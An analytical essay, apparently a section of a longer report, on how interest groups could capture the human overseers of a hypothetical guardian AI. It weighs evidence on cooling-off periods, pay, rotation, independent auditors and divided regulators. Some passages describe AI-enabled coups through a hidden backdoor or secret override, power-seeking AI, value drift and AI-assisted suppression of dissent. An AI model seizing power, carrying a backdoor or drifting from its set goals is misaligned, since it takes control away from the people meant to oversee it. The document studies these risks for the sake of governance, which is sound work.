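Rebellion usually needs soldiers who refuse to fire or officials who refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that successfully controlled AI systems would not take bribes, build up their own power or challenge authority out of conviction. The first two traits are welcome in a guardian, but the third means that it would obey captured overseers even when a conscientious police officer might refuse.

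New technologies have also upset old regimes, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. If a guardian decides which inventions people may develop, captured overseers could have it block a similarly disruptive one as a threat.

The importance of succession is less clear. Caplan considers it by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. However, Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Overseers would presumably retire and die like other officials, and each vacancy would give both reformers and the vaccine consortium an opportunity.

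These comparisons may overstate how long capture would last. It usually takes a war or a revolution to remove a dictator, but a legislature can remove a regulator with a vote. If elected governments could still dismiss the overseers, an interest group would have to keep control of the overseers and prevent those governments from acting. The danger is much greater if only the overseers can instruct the guardian or amend its charter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time, because no other state would compete with it and AI could help preserve it.

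Finnveden and his co-authors also note that an institution could be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. They think this might be desirable if those decisions came from democratic voting or moral reflection. A guardian that answered only to its overseers would be such an institution, and any group that wanted to change the world's rules would know to approach the overseers.

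### What would make capture easier or harder

Far more money and power would depend on a guardian's overseers than on any existing regulator, as the example of the ten exempt firms suggested. There might also be only a dozen overseers to persuade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced AI could threaten existing institutions, for instance by using it to persuade specific important decision-makers. If the overseers exempted one group from the guardian's limit on machine intelligence, that group could use its better AI to work out how to influence the overseers again.

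People harmed by a bad national regulator can sometimes move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government, and that voters would know even less about its decisions than about their own state's. Capture would also be harder to detect without a second authority. Economists could compare the Civil Aeronautics Board's fares with those on flights it did not regulate, but no such comparison would be possible if one guardian governed every laboratory on Earth.

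There would be fewer disasters to prompt reform. Governments reformed the oil regulator, NISA and the FAA only after disasters. A guardian under captured overseers might go on preventing catastrophes while it enriched the overseers' friends. The public would then never get the kind of shock that led to reform in those three cases. The guardian's success at preventing catastrophes could therefore reduce the table's yearly chance of ending capture.

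Captured overseers could also use the guardian's enforcement powers against their critics. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it pressured the government. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. It also suggests that checks on power might survive if many parties had capable AI. The 2024 guardian AI proposal would rule this out because it keeps every other mind below a fixed ceiling.

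A guardian could help prevent capture by tracing secret payments far better than any auditor, provided it was instructed to watch its own overseers. But firms could still offer the overseers jobs instead of bribes.

Advanced AI might make these bargains easier to keep. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, an official believes only a small part of what a firm might promise her, because no court will enforce the promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. If a company could make such a commitment without the guardian noticing, it could credibly promise an overseer nearly the full value of her decision to the company. A guardian would therefore have to detect secret agreements as well as secret payments.

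Overseers who never needed another job would have less reason to please a future employer. That would not have helped much in the vaccine story, because the new overseer's loyalties came from her previous job.

The most direct protection would be goals that officials cannot change. If the guardian's charter had fixed the meaning of "threat", the consortium could not have widened it. Finnveden and his co-authors describe one way to keep the interpretation from gradually changing. The institution would keep an untouched copy of the original AI and consult it about difficult cases, to notice if the working version had begun to judge them differently.

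But a fixed definition might omit a danger that nobody had imagined when the founders wrote it. An interest group might also have helped write it, and keeping the definition unchanged would then preserve that group's advantage.

### Goertzel's reply to "power corrupts"

Goertzel answered the objection that his proposed AI nanny might make itself a dictator. He replied that "power corrupts" is "a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems". An AI built to pursue certain goals, he argued, has no reason to abandon them just because it has become powerful. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to an AI that had to compete with others of similar strength, and his nanny would have no such competitors.

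This is plausible, though not certain. Finnveden and his co-authors know of no credible objection to the idea that AI systems could have completely stable values, but they say they cannot rule out every source of drift. Humans seem to store their values in many separate habits and intuitions. If an AI did the same, new experiences might occasionally change what it wanted.

Even if Goertzel is right about the AI, his reply doesn't protect the overseers from capture, because they are human. His nanny would listen to intelligent, thoughtful humans, and the virologist from the vaccine consortium is both. The nanny might accept her definition of a threat without its own character changing. She need not be corrupt either, since she asked for nothing for herself.

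One could use Goertzel's reply to argue against having overseers at all. If the humans are the corruptible part, it seems odd to put them in charge of the part that is not. The best reason to keep them is that the designers may have made a mistake, and a guardian that takes no instructions would carry on with it forever. That reason is strongest soon after launch, when people are most likely to discover design errors. It weakens if the overseers find nothing to correct for a century, while the accumulated chance of capture keeps growing. But it would not disappear, because a new technology could expose an old mistake at any time.

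### Sudden coups and gradual disempowerment

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a faster danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. In the extreme case, millions of superintelligent systems could help one person attempt it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which quotes that paper, calls this a "snap coup". Whoever controlled a superintelligence could overcome any existing political or military authority, and might gain that control through a backdoor that an engineer or hacker had hidden in the system. Goertzel's critic similarly suspected the nanny's builders of adding a secret override.

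A snap coup would have a culprit and probably a date, whereas the vaccine consortium never breaks into anything. Engineers could protect the guardian against a coup by making it obey only its lawful overseers. This would not stop an interest group that had already won the overseers over, and it might make the overseers a more attractive target, since nobody else could give the guardian orders.

The dangers can overlap, though. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect that exclusive access to advanced AI would help a government gradually dismantle a democracy, because the AI could plan political strategy, write propaganda and identify weaknesses in the constitution. A group that had captured a few overseers might use such help to take control of the rest.

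Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger that requires no plot. They argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to educate them and give them some say. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, the same could happen everywhere, as each company and government made sensible local decisions to replace people with machines.

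*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors together. Capture, by contrast, requires an interest group's intent. If the overseers relaxed a rule because the whole economy had come to depend on the forbidden technology, that would be drift, and a ban on gifts or industry jobs would not affect it.

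*Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the two scenarios Jedlička examines most closely, does address why people would not simply notice the trend and stop it. The paper argues that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. This answers part of Jedlička's objection, but it does not show that opposition would fail everywhere.

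Drift could also make capture harder to reverse. The public can force a government to dismiss captured overseers only if it has leverage over that government, and a strike or a tax revolt puts little pressure on a state that relies on machines. In the table's terms, drift would lower the yearly chance of ending capture from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent, even if no interest group had planned it.

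## Do rules on officials' pay, tenure and later jobs prevent capture?

If captured overseers would be hard to remove, it makes sense to stop interest groups from winning them over. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) that policies to prevent capture aim, among other things, to give the industry less to gain from it and to reduce the inducements the industry can offer. Laffont and Tirole concentrated on reducing the gain. Cooling-off periods, high salaries and staff rotation are meant to make the inducements less tempting.

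### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes a former official less useful to an employer, who therefore has less reason to reward her for leniency. American federal law mostly restricts what former officials may do in a new job, rather than which jobs they may take. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, they may never represent a private party on a particular matter they handled in government, and for two years this ban extends to a broader range of issues.

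Senior officials face a further one-year ban on contacting their old agency on anyone's behalf. During that year, a senior lawyer who has left the SEC for a law firm can't write to the SEC, attend a meeting with its staff, or comment on its proposed rules. She can still use her expertise to advise the firm's clients in private, and she can discuss SEC business with members of Congress.

The effect of a temporary ban on later jobs depends on how quickly a former official's contacts lose their value. Suppose her contacts are worth $300,000 to an employer in her first year out of office, and a third less in each later year. They are worth $900,000 altogether, so a one-year ban removes a third of their value and a two-year ban removes more than half. If a guardian's overseers served for decades, a former colleague's contacts with them might lose only 5 per cent of their value each year. Those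 contacts would be worth $6 million in total, and a one-year ban would remove only a twentieth of that.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) provides the best evidence that officials care about these bans. It uses payroll records for 22 million people who worked for the federal government between 2004 and 2021. The one-year ban applies only to employees whose basic salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). An official who wants to keep her choice of later jobs open can avoid the ban by earning slightly less.

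Many officials seem to keep their salaries below the threshold that triggers the ban. In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the regulator of commodity trading, significantly more employees than expected had salaries just below it. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors estimate that 49 per cent of staff in these agencies respond to the incentive, and that they give up $6,400 in pay on average. The SEC provides a check because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and their salaries clustered just below the threshold to a significant degree only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff, who face a one-year lobbying ban if they earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary.

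The size of the response is less certain than its existence. Three months earlier, in a July 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues had estimated the share who respond at 31 per cent and the average pay cut at $11,000.

Avoiding a ban does not prove that an official treats companies gently. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors found that agencies where officials' pay clustered below the threshold imposed about nine fewer rules each than other agencies, but those agencies also differ in their powers and in the industries they regulate. The change at the SEC is a better test. Once the ban applied, lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that they had held back when they could move freely to private jobs. But some of the increase may reflect a change in which lawyers were above the threshold, if those who wanted private jobs kept their pay below it.

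This result also seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that the SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had been unusually tough. Both can be true, because tough lawyers may get the best offers but would be even tougher if they had no prospect of such offers.

### Do bans drive away good officials?

The usual objection to cooling-off periods is that able people will not take a public job that limits their next one. Brezis and Weiss (1997) add that officials learn a great deal about an industry while regulating it, so a total ban on working there afterwards wastes useful knowledge.

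Kalmenovitz and his co-authors built a model to estimate the ban's effect on recruitment and found it very small. Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce the supply of federal staff by 0.13 per cent and leniency by 0.5 per cent. Abolishing it would raise recruitment by 0.2 per cent and leniency by 1.7 per cent. The last figure was 1.3 per cent in the July draft and almost 3 per cent in the version that Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* summarises, but the effect on recruitment is small in all three versions.

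This is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, officials can avoid the ban by earning less, and a ban they could not avoid would presumably deter more of them. Second, the model includes the number of recruits but not their quality. The employees who cluster below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. The people most sensitive to the ban therefore seem to be among the best, and some of them avoid the senior posts where they would be most useful.

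Limited evidence from American states supports the same conclusion. Law and Long (2012), *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, traced the later careers of 97 of 129 state utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from later working on their old cases served about 3.2 years less than others, a large difference given the average of 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. Law and Long (2011), *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners covered by such laws had less expertise.

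Law and Long suggest that the type of ban explains the shorter terms. Every extra year in office adds cases that commissioners could not work on later, which gives them a reason to leave early. Otherwise, officials with worse outside prospects might be expected to stay. They warn that their sample is small, and states with these laws may differ from the rest in other ways.

### What happened to electricity prices

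Law and Long also tested whether the laws helped the public. Utility commissioners set the prices electricity companies may charge, so a captured commission should allow higher ones. Between 1960 and 1996, many states restricted the jobs their employees could take after leaving government. The laws covered public employees in general and hardly ever mentioned utility commissioners, so legislators probably did not pass them because of electricity prices. Law and Long could therefore compare how prices changed in states with and without a law.

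Electricity prices did not change significantly for households and shops. Industrial customers paid 5 to 9 per cent less in the first four years after a law, but the effect then disappeared. Law and Long offer several explanations. Companies that use a lot of electricity were well organised and could still hire former commissioners, so they may have gained influence when the utilities lost it. The effect may have ended because the utilities found other ways to influence the commissioners, such as campaign contributions, and because commissioners eventually have to let prices follow costs.

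Even the temporary fall may be smaller than it looks. In the five years before a law, industrial prices were already 3 to 4 per cent lower than the model would otherwise predict, although this gap was not statistically significant. Measured from the year before the law, the extra fall was only about 1 to 5 percentage points. Using the same method, Law and Long also found significantly lower household prices three and five years before a law was passed, which they call an anomaly. The method may therefore also produce false effects after a law is passed.

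The laws did not stop utility commissioners from moving to the industries they had regulated. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) describes research by Jared Heern of Brown University on the 818 state utility commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020. He could trace the later careers of 473, and half of those 473 went to an industry they had regulated or to related work such as consulting. By then a majority of states had some restriction on later jobs.

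An agency also has to know where its staff go when they leave. According to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020), the GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had no process for collecting this information. Without it, the FDIC could not easily tell whose past work to check for favours. FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs* reports that the FDIC then began a three-year trial in which departing bank examiners had to disclose their next job. Reviewing past work lets honest examiners take any job they like, so it should deter fewer recruits than a ban, but it can only catch favours that left evidence in the files.

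### High pay and forfeitable pensions

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying officials so well that they would not risk their jobs for a bribe. The economist Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out a simple version. An official earns a salary *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. If she takes a bribe *b*, there is a chance *p* that someone detects it, and she then loses the bribe and has to live on *v*. Otherwise she keeps both the bribe and her salary. Taking the bribe does not pay if

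*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

In the earlier example, the maker of the DNA printer could offer the overseer at most $80. The extra salary she would need depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Extra salary needed to deter an $80 bribe |
|---|---|
| 20% | $320 |
| 50% | $80 |
| 80% | $20 |

A government can therefore save a great deal on salaries by catching more bribes. Olken points out that the chance of detection may depend on how many officials are corrupt, because honest colleagues are more likely to report a bribe. If the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest, the government needs to pay the $320 premium when 20 per cent are honest, but only $20 when 80 per cent are. A temporary pay rise or crackdown could then have a permanent effect, since a smaller premium would be enough once most officials had become honest.

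Jobs with a large premium would attract many applicants who wanted only the money. Becker and Stigler proposed charging new officials an entry fee equal to the premium, so that over a career they would earn no more than the market rate. But a government could then dismiss honest officials to sell their jobs again.

The premium can also be a pension that an official forfeits if she is caught. This is most useful near retirement, when she has little future salary left to lose. In *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, Johnsen and Marcus (2020) apply the idea to American police officers, but they argue from theory and do not test it.

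A high salary deters nothing if an official receives it whatever she does, which is why salary cannot change a regulator's behaviour in Brezis and Weiss's model. High pay also does little about the revolving door, because no government dismisses an official for taking a lawful job after she leaves. Better pay may persuade her to stay longer, but the federal employees who gave up $6,400 did so to protect their prospects elsewhere.

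The best test of pay in Olken's lecture comes from public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in September 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared what hospitals paid for identical supplies and found that prices fell by 14.6 per cent in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense. In the next seven months, under lighter monitoring, prices were still 9.7 per cent below their original level.

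Purchasing officers' pay made no clear difference while monitoring was intense. When monitoring eased, hospitals that paid officers 10 per cent more than they could expect elsewhere bought supplies for roughly 2.5 per cent less. This is what Becker and Stigler's theory predicts. Higher pay deters corruption when detection is possible but uncertain, because officials who are never checked have no fear of losing their jobs, and those who are always checked will behave even if badly paid. However, salaries did not change during the study, so the lower prices may reflect better management at the hospitals that paid more. The result also rests on 544 purchases in one city.

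Olken also describes Niehaus and Sukhtankar's study of an Indian public works scheme. When officials could gain more from corruption on one type of project, they stole less from another, apparently to avoid endangering their position. This supports the assumption that officials consider what they could lose, although these officials risked losing the chance to steal more.

### When honesty costs too much

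In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) compared three salaries for tax inspectors to ask whether a government should pay for honesty at all. A "reservation wage" matches what an inspector could earn elsewhere, and an "efficiency wage" is high enough to deter bribery. A "capitulation wage" is so low that only dishonest people, who expect to live partly on bribes, will take the job. Any of the three can bring in the most tax after costs, depending on the circumstances. In a later model by Caserta, Ferrante and Reito, the government likewise sometimes does best to pay as little as possible and ignore the corruption.

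Paying officials enough to deter bribery can cost a government more than the bribery does. As a simplified example, suppose 100 inspectors each assess $100,000 in tax, and half of them would accept a $20,000 bribe to overlook it. If the government detects 20 per cent of bribes and collects the tax in those cases, it loses $4 million. To deter bribery, it would have to pay every inspector an extra $80,000, or $8 million in total, because it cannot tell which of them are dishonest. If it detected 80 per cent of bribes, it would lose only $1 million, but the extra pay needed would fall to $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total, so high pay would be worth the money.

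This reasoning suits a tax office, which can treat a bribe as lost revenue, but it applies poorly to a safety agency. A government that tolerated dishonest overseers because honest ones cost too much would risk one of them approving a machine that prints lethal viruses. The harm from one bad decision could exceed almost any salary bill, so paying overseers a large premium would make sense if someone was likely to catch bribes.

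### Rotation and term limits

Rotation moves officials to new posts before they and a company can build the trust a secret deal requires. It might also reduce cultural capture, since an examiner who spends ten years with the same bankers is likely to make friends among them.

The German federal government regularly rotates staff to prevent corruption. Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested in a laboratory whether this works. Volunteers played either a potential briber or a public official. In one version pairs stayed the same throughout, and in the other he matched each person at random with someone new in every round. Random matching significantly reduced the size of bribes and the number of wasteful decisions that officials made because of them.

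Later experiments broadly agree but differ on who changes their behaviour. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were more likely to keep a bribe without returning the favour if it came from a stranger. German participants playing firms seem to have expected this, and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer wasteful decisions.

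These experiments randomised who met whom, so they show clearly that rotation weakens a personal bargain. But a company can also build a reputation for rewarding lenient officials, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, and that reputation outlasts any one official. Rotation would not help much against a company that had publicly hired every lenient overseer for twenty years.

Rotation also reduces expertise. An examiner who needs two years to understand a large bank would understand it for only a third of her time there if she moved every three years, compared with 80 per cent if she moved every ten. Agrell and Gautier argued that a less capable regulator gets worse information from the industry, so rotation could reduce bribery while making information capture easier.

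Bank regulators have decided that rotation is worth this drawback for some jobs. In November 2024 the GAO reported that the FDIC, unlike other American bank regulators, did not require case managers for large banks to rotate after a few years. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a later letter in which the GAO again advised the FDIC to introduce rotation. The GAO's comparison does not show whether examiners who rotate are stricter.

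The nearest field evidence concerns officials whom politicians removed. *Oust the Louse* (Hauge, Jamison and Prieger, 2012) found that American utility commissioners were more likely to be removed when electricity prices were high, and that prices tended to be lower after a removal. Part of the drop may have happened anyway, since unusually high prices often fall. The risk of losing her job over high prices also gives a commissioner a reason to keep them down, which rotation on a fixed date does not. The study therefore supports letting elected politicians dismiss officials more than it supports rotating them on a schedule.

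Term limits go further than rotation because they remove officials from the institution. They break up relationships inside it, but they also create more former officials who need work. If a guardian had twelve overseers who each served six years, 120 would leave over 60 years, compared with 24 if they served 30-year terms. Each departure would give a company another chance to show that it rewards officials who favored it. A government that wanted short terms would therefore need stricter rules on later jobs, which might make it harder to recruit good overseers.

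### Which remedy has the best evidence?

Cooling-off periods rank first because studies of them follow real officials whose careers are at stake. There is strong evidence that officials respond to a ban, but much weaker evidence that it improves their decisions. High pay combined with monitoring ranks second, mainly because of one study in one city. Rotation ranks third because its experiments, though better controlled than the studies of the first two measures, used bribes that were part of a game. Forfeitable pensions and strict term limits rank last because the case for them is mostly theoretical.

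| Remedy | Best test | What was at stake in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Federal salaries and SEC enforcement | A year's contact with the old agency, for which officials gave up about $6,400 |
| High pay with monitoring | Hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires | The price of hospital supplies |
| Rotation | Laboratory bribery games | Payoffs in an experiment |
| Forfeitable pensions and term limits | None comparable | — |

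The stakes in every test in this table were small compared with those of a guardian's decisions. This matters especially for pay, because the salary premium needed to deter a bribe rises in proportion to the bribe. In the earlier example of the ten exempt firms, one firm could offer an overseer $8 billion for a year's exemption. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, she would need an extra $32 billion in pay to refuse it. At 99 per cent she would need about $81 million, and at 99.9 per cent about $8 million, which a world government could afford to pay each of a dozen people.

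## Do outside checks and divided authority prevent capture?

High pay deters bribery only if somebody is likely to detect the bribe. But the people who check on officials may also take bribes, or earn their living from the businesses they check. The best evidence on how to keep checkers honest comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, many factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure what they release into the air and water. The auditor reports to the state's pollution board, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested over two years whether auditors would be more honest if someone else hired them.

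The existing rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and made four changes there:

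- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, and late in the second year the colleges repeated some readings there too. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of their soot and dust readings as just under the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory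 within the limit.

The four changes cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. The factories also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, though the fall shrinks to about 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

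The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports changed factories' behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 per cent when it was more than ten times the limit.

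Because each factory got all the changes together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another, since an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no repeat readings, and could still win business by being lenient if auditors weren't assigned at random. There is some separate evidence for the bonus, because reported pollution jumped when it began, and only at the factories where it applied.

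In 2015 the pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. The auditors' honesty since then is less clear. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors. The two-year trial gave such relationships little time to form.

The result is a strong argument against letting a company choose and pay its own auditor, as AI companies still do with most of their evaluators. But the Gujarat board helped design the trial and wanted accurate reports. If the factories had captured the board, it could have assigned them the most lenient auditors or ignored the findings. The trial therefore shows how an honest authority can get accurate information, but not how to prevent the authority from being captured.

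### Two regulators instead of one

Dividing authority may help prevent capture, because no single official then has much to offer the firm. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that this can help even if none of the officials is committed to the public interest. Each regulator handles only part of the task and sees only part of the evidence, which limits the bargain she can strike with the firm.

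Suppose, as a simplified example, that the DNA printer has two dangerous features: it can print very long strands, and users can switch off its safety filter. If both stay secret, the company gains $100. If one becomes known, governments restrict the machine, and keeping the other secret is worth only $30. As before, each dollar an overseer receives costs the company $1.25.

A single overseer who knew about both features could get up to $80 for her silence. Suppose instead that two overseers each investigate one feature, and neither knows what the other has found. An overseer who wants to name a price the company will always accept can ask only for what her silence is worth when the other feature has come out, which is $30 to the company, or $24 to her. The government could then keep both honest with rewards of $24 each, or $48 in total instead of $80.

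The result depends on overseers making such safe offers, as Laffont and Martimort acknowledge. An overseer who was willing to risk a refusal could ask for $56, betting that her colleague had kept quiet. If the two overseers shared what they knew, they could bargain with the company as one, and the advantage of separating them would disappear.

In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that dividing authority between two regulators reduces the firm's rent but also makes production less efficient. Martimort suggests that governments may accept this tradeoff because they have trouble keeping their own promises.

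It also matters whether a company needs the approval of both regulators or only one. Laffont (2013), in *Multiregulation and Development*, distinguishes two errors, accepting a bad project and rejecting a good one. Suppose each regulator approves 10 per cent of dangerous products and rejects 20 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Dangerous products approved | Safe products rejected |
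|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 10% | 20% |
| Two regulators, and both must approve | 1% | 36% |
| Two regulators, and either may approve | 19% | 4% |

Requiring both approvals prevents far more disasters, but it also blocks many more useful inventions. If either approval is enough, the public is less safe than with a single regulator. These figures would change if the two regulators tended to make the same mistakes. Two boards of overseers who read the same report from the same guardian might almost always agree, in which case the second would add little.

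The same distinction applies to capture. A company that needs approval from two regulators has to win over both, while a company that needs approval from only one of them can go to whichever is friendlier. Splitting an agency by task, as the United States did with its offshore oil regulator, creates neither situation, because a single office still judges safety.

### American banks and their two supervisors

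American banking is an unusually clear example of two regulators doing the same job. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot arrange for the gentler examiner to come in a bad year.

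*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare how federal and state examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Examiners rate a bank's safety from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades, and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the ratings of a bank's management, which leave the most room for judgment.

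The banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal examiners. Their lending grew at the same pace, which suggests that stricter supervision did not cut off credit, at least in the short run.

Several results suggest that the states were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too strict. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. Individual banks with a past gap one standard deviation larger were also about 40 per cent more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

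The study also looked at what happened when these banks moved to the alternating schedule from federal examinations in every cycle. After the change, they received better ratings and held slightly less capital than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Alternating saved the banks some paperwork, but it meant they faced the stricter examiner only half the time.

The evidence that capture explains the states' leniency is weak. State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, probably because they worried about jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budgets on training were stricter, and so were states where more examiners later took jobs in finance. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, those last states should have been more lenient, though this result compares whole states rather than individual examiners.

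One finding that does fit capture is that state departments were more lenient toward large banks, which pay them the most. The states charge banks for supervision according to their size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the leniency could have an innocent explanation. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013 they found no support for corruption as a cause.

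The state supervisors' professional association disputed the research in formal comments on the first version (CSBS, 2012). Critics also pointed out that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors that came out well. This is a fair reason for other researchers to repeat the study, though the fixed schedule makes a gap this large hard to explain away.

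A bank that dislikes its supervisor can sometimes switch to another by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 because its existing supervisors had begun to question its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets when it collapsed in 2008. A congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on delays that arose because the office and the FDIC did not supervise the bank consistently.

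Two supervisors therefore gave banks an opportunity that a single supervisor would not have. Agencies may also compete to be lenient if they lose fees or influence when firms leave. If two boards of overseers could each grant exemptions from a guardian's rules, companies and governments would have good reason to apply to the more permissive one.

### Watchdogs at the table

An interest group's opponents can also act as a check if they can object before a decision takes effect. Laffont and Tirole modeled a regulator who may side with the industry but has to hold a hearing, where advocacy groups can get a proposed rule changed. In their model, how much freedom a government should give its regulator over a firm's prices and payments depends partly on how wasteful collusion would be and how well the advocacy groups do their job.

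Suppose a watchdog would discover the DNA printer's danger and get the decision reversed 60 per cent of the time. The average value to the company of a single overseer's silence would then fall from $100 to $40, and the most the company could offer her would fall from $80 to $32. A watchdog can therefore make bribery less attractive even if it loses many of its cases.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a more ambitious version in the early 1990s, which they called "tripartism". They would give a public interest group three powers:

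- access to all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with a firm
- the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court

Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulation often works best when a firm fixes problems willingly and an inspector forgives small lapses, so they did not want regulators and firms to become enemies. But an inspector used to forgiving small lapses may start to forgive large ones. Including a third party can allow the cooperation to continue while making a corrupt favour harder to hide. Trade union safety representatives play a similar role in many workplaces, and they have a personal interest in noticing a dangerous machine.

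The usual objection is that firms can capture the watchdog too. A campaign group may need donations, and its staff may want jobs in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that the watchdog's role should be contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too lenient. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge which group has become too lenient. If the regulator decides, a captured regulator can choose a compliant watchdog.

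Adding a second watchdog also helps less if the same industry is trying to capture both. Suppose an industry has a 10 per cent chance of capturing the first and a 20 per cent chance of capturing the second. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is only 2 per cent. But an industry rich and determined enough to capture one is more likely to capture the other, particularly if both recruit from the same small profession.

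Watchdogs can also act in their own interest. A group that raises money by fighting companies may oppose a reasonable settlement. Like the environmentalists in Laffont and Tirole's factory example, it may also want some evidence to stay hidden.

The case for tripartism rests mainly on theory and examples, and its first power, access to the overseers' information, would be hard to apply to a guardian. Some of that information would be dangerous, such as the recipe for a lethal virus, and each additional group that saw it could leak it. Overseers would therefore have a legitimate reason to keep the most important evidence from watchdogs, and captured overseers could give the same reason.

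### Regulators whom a president cannot dismiss

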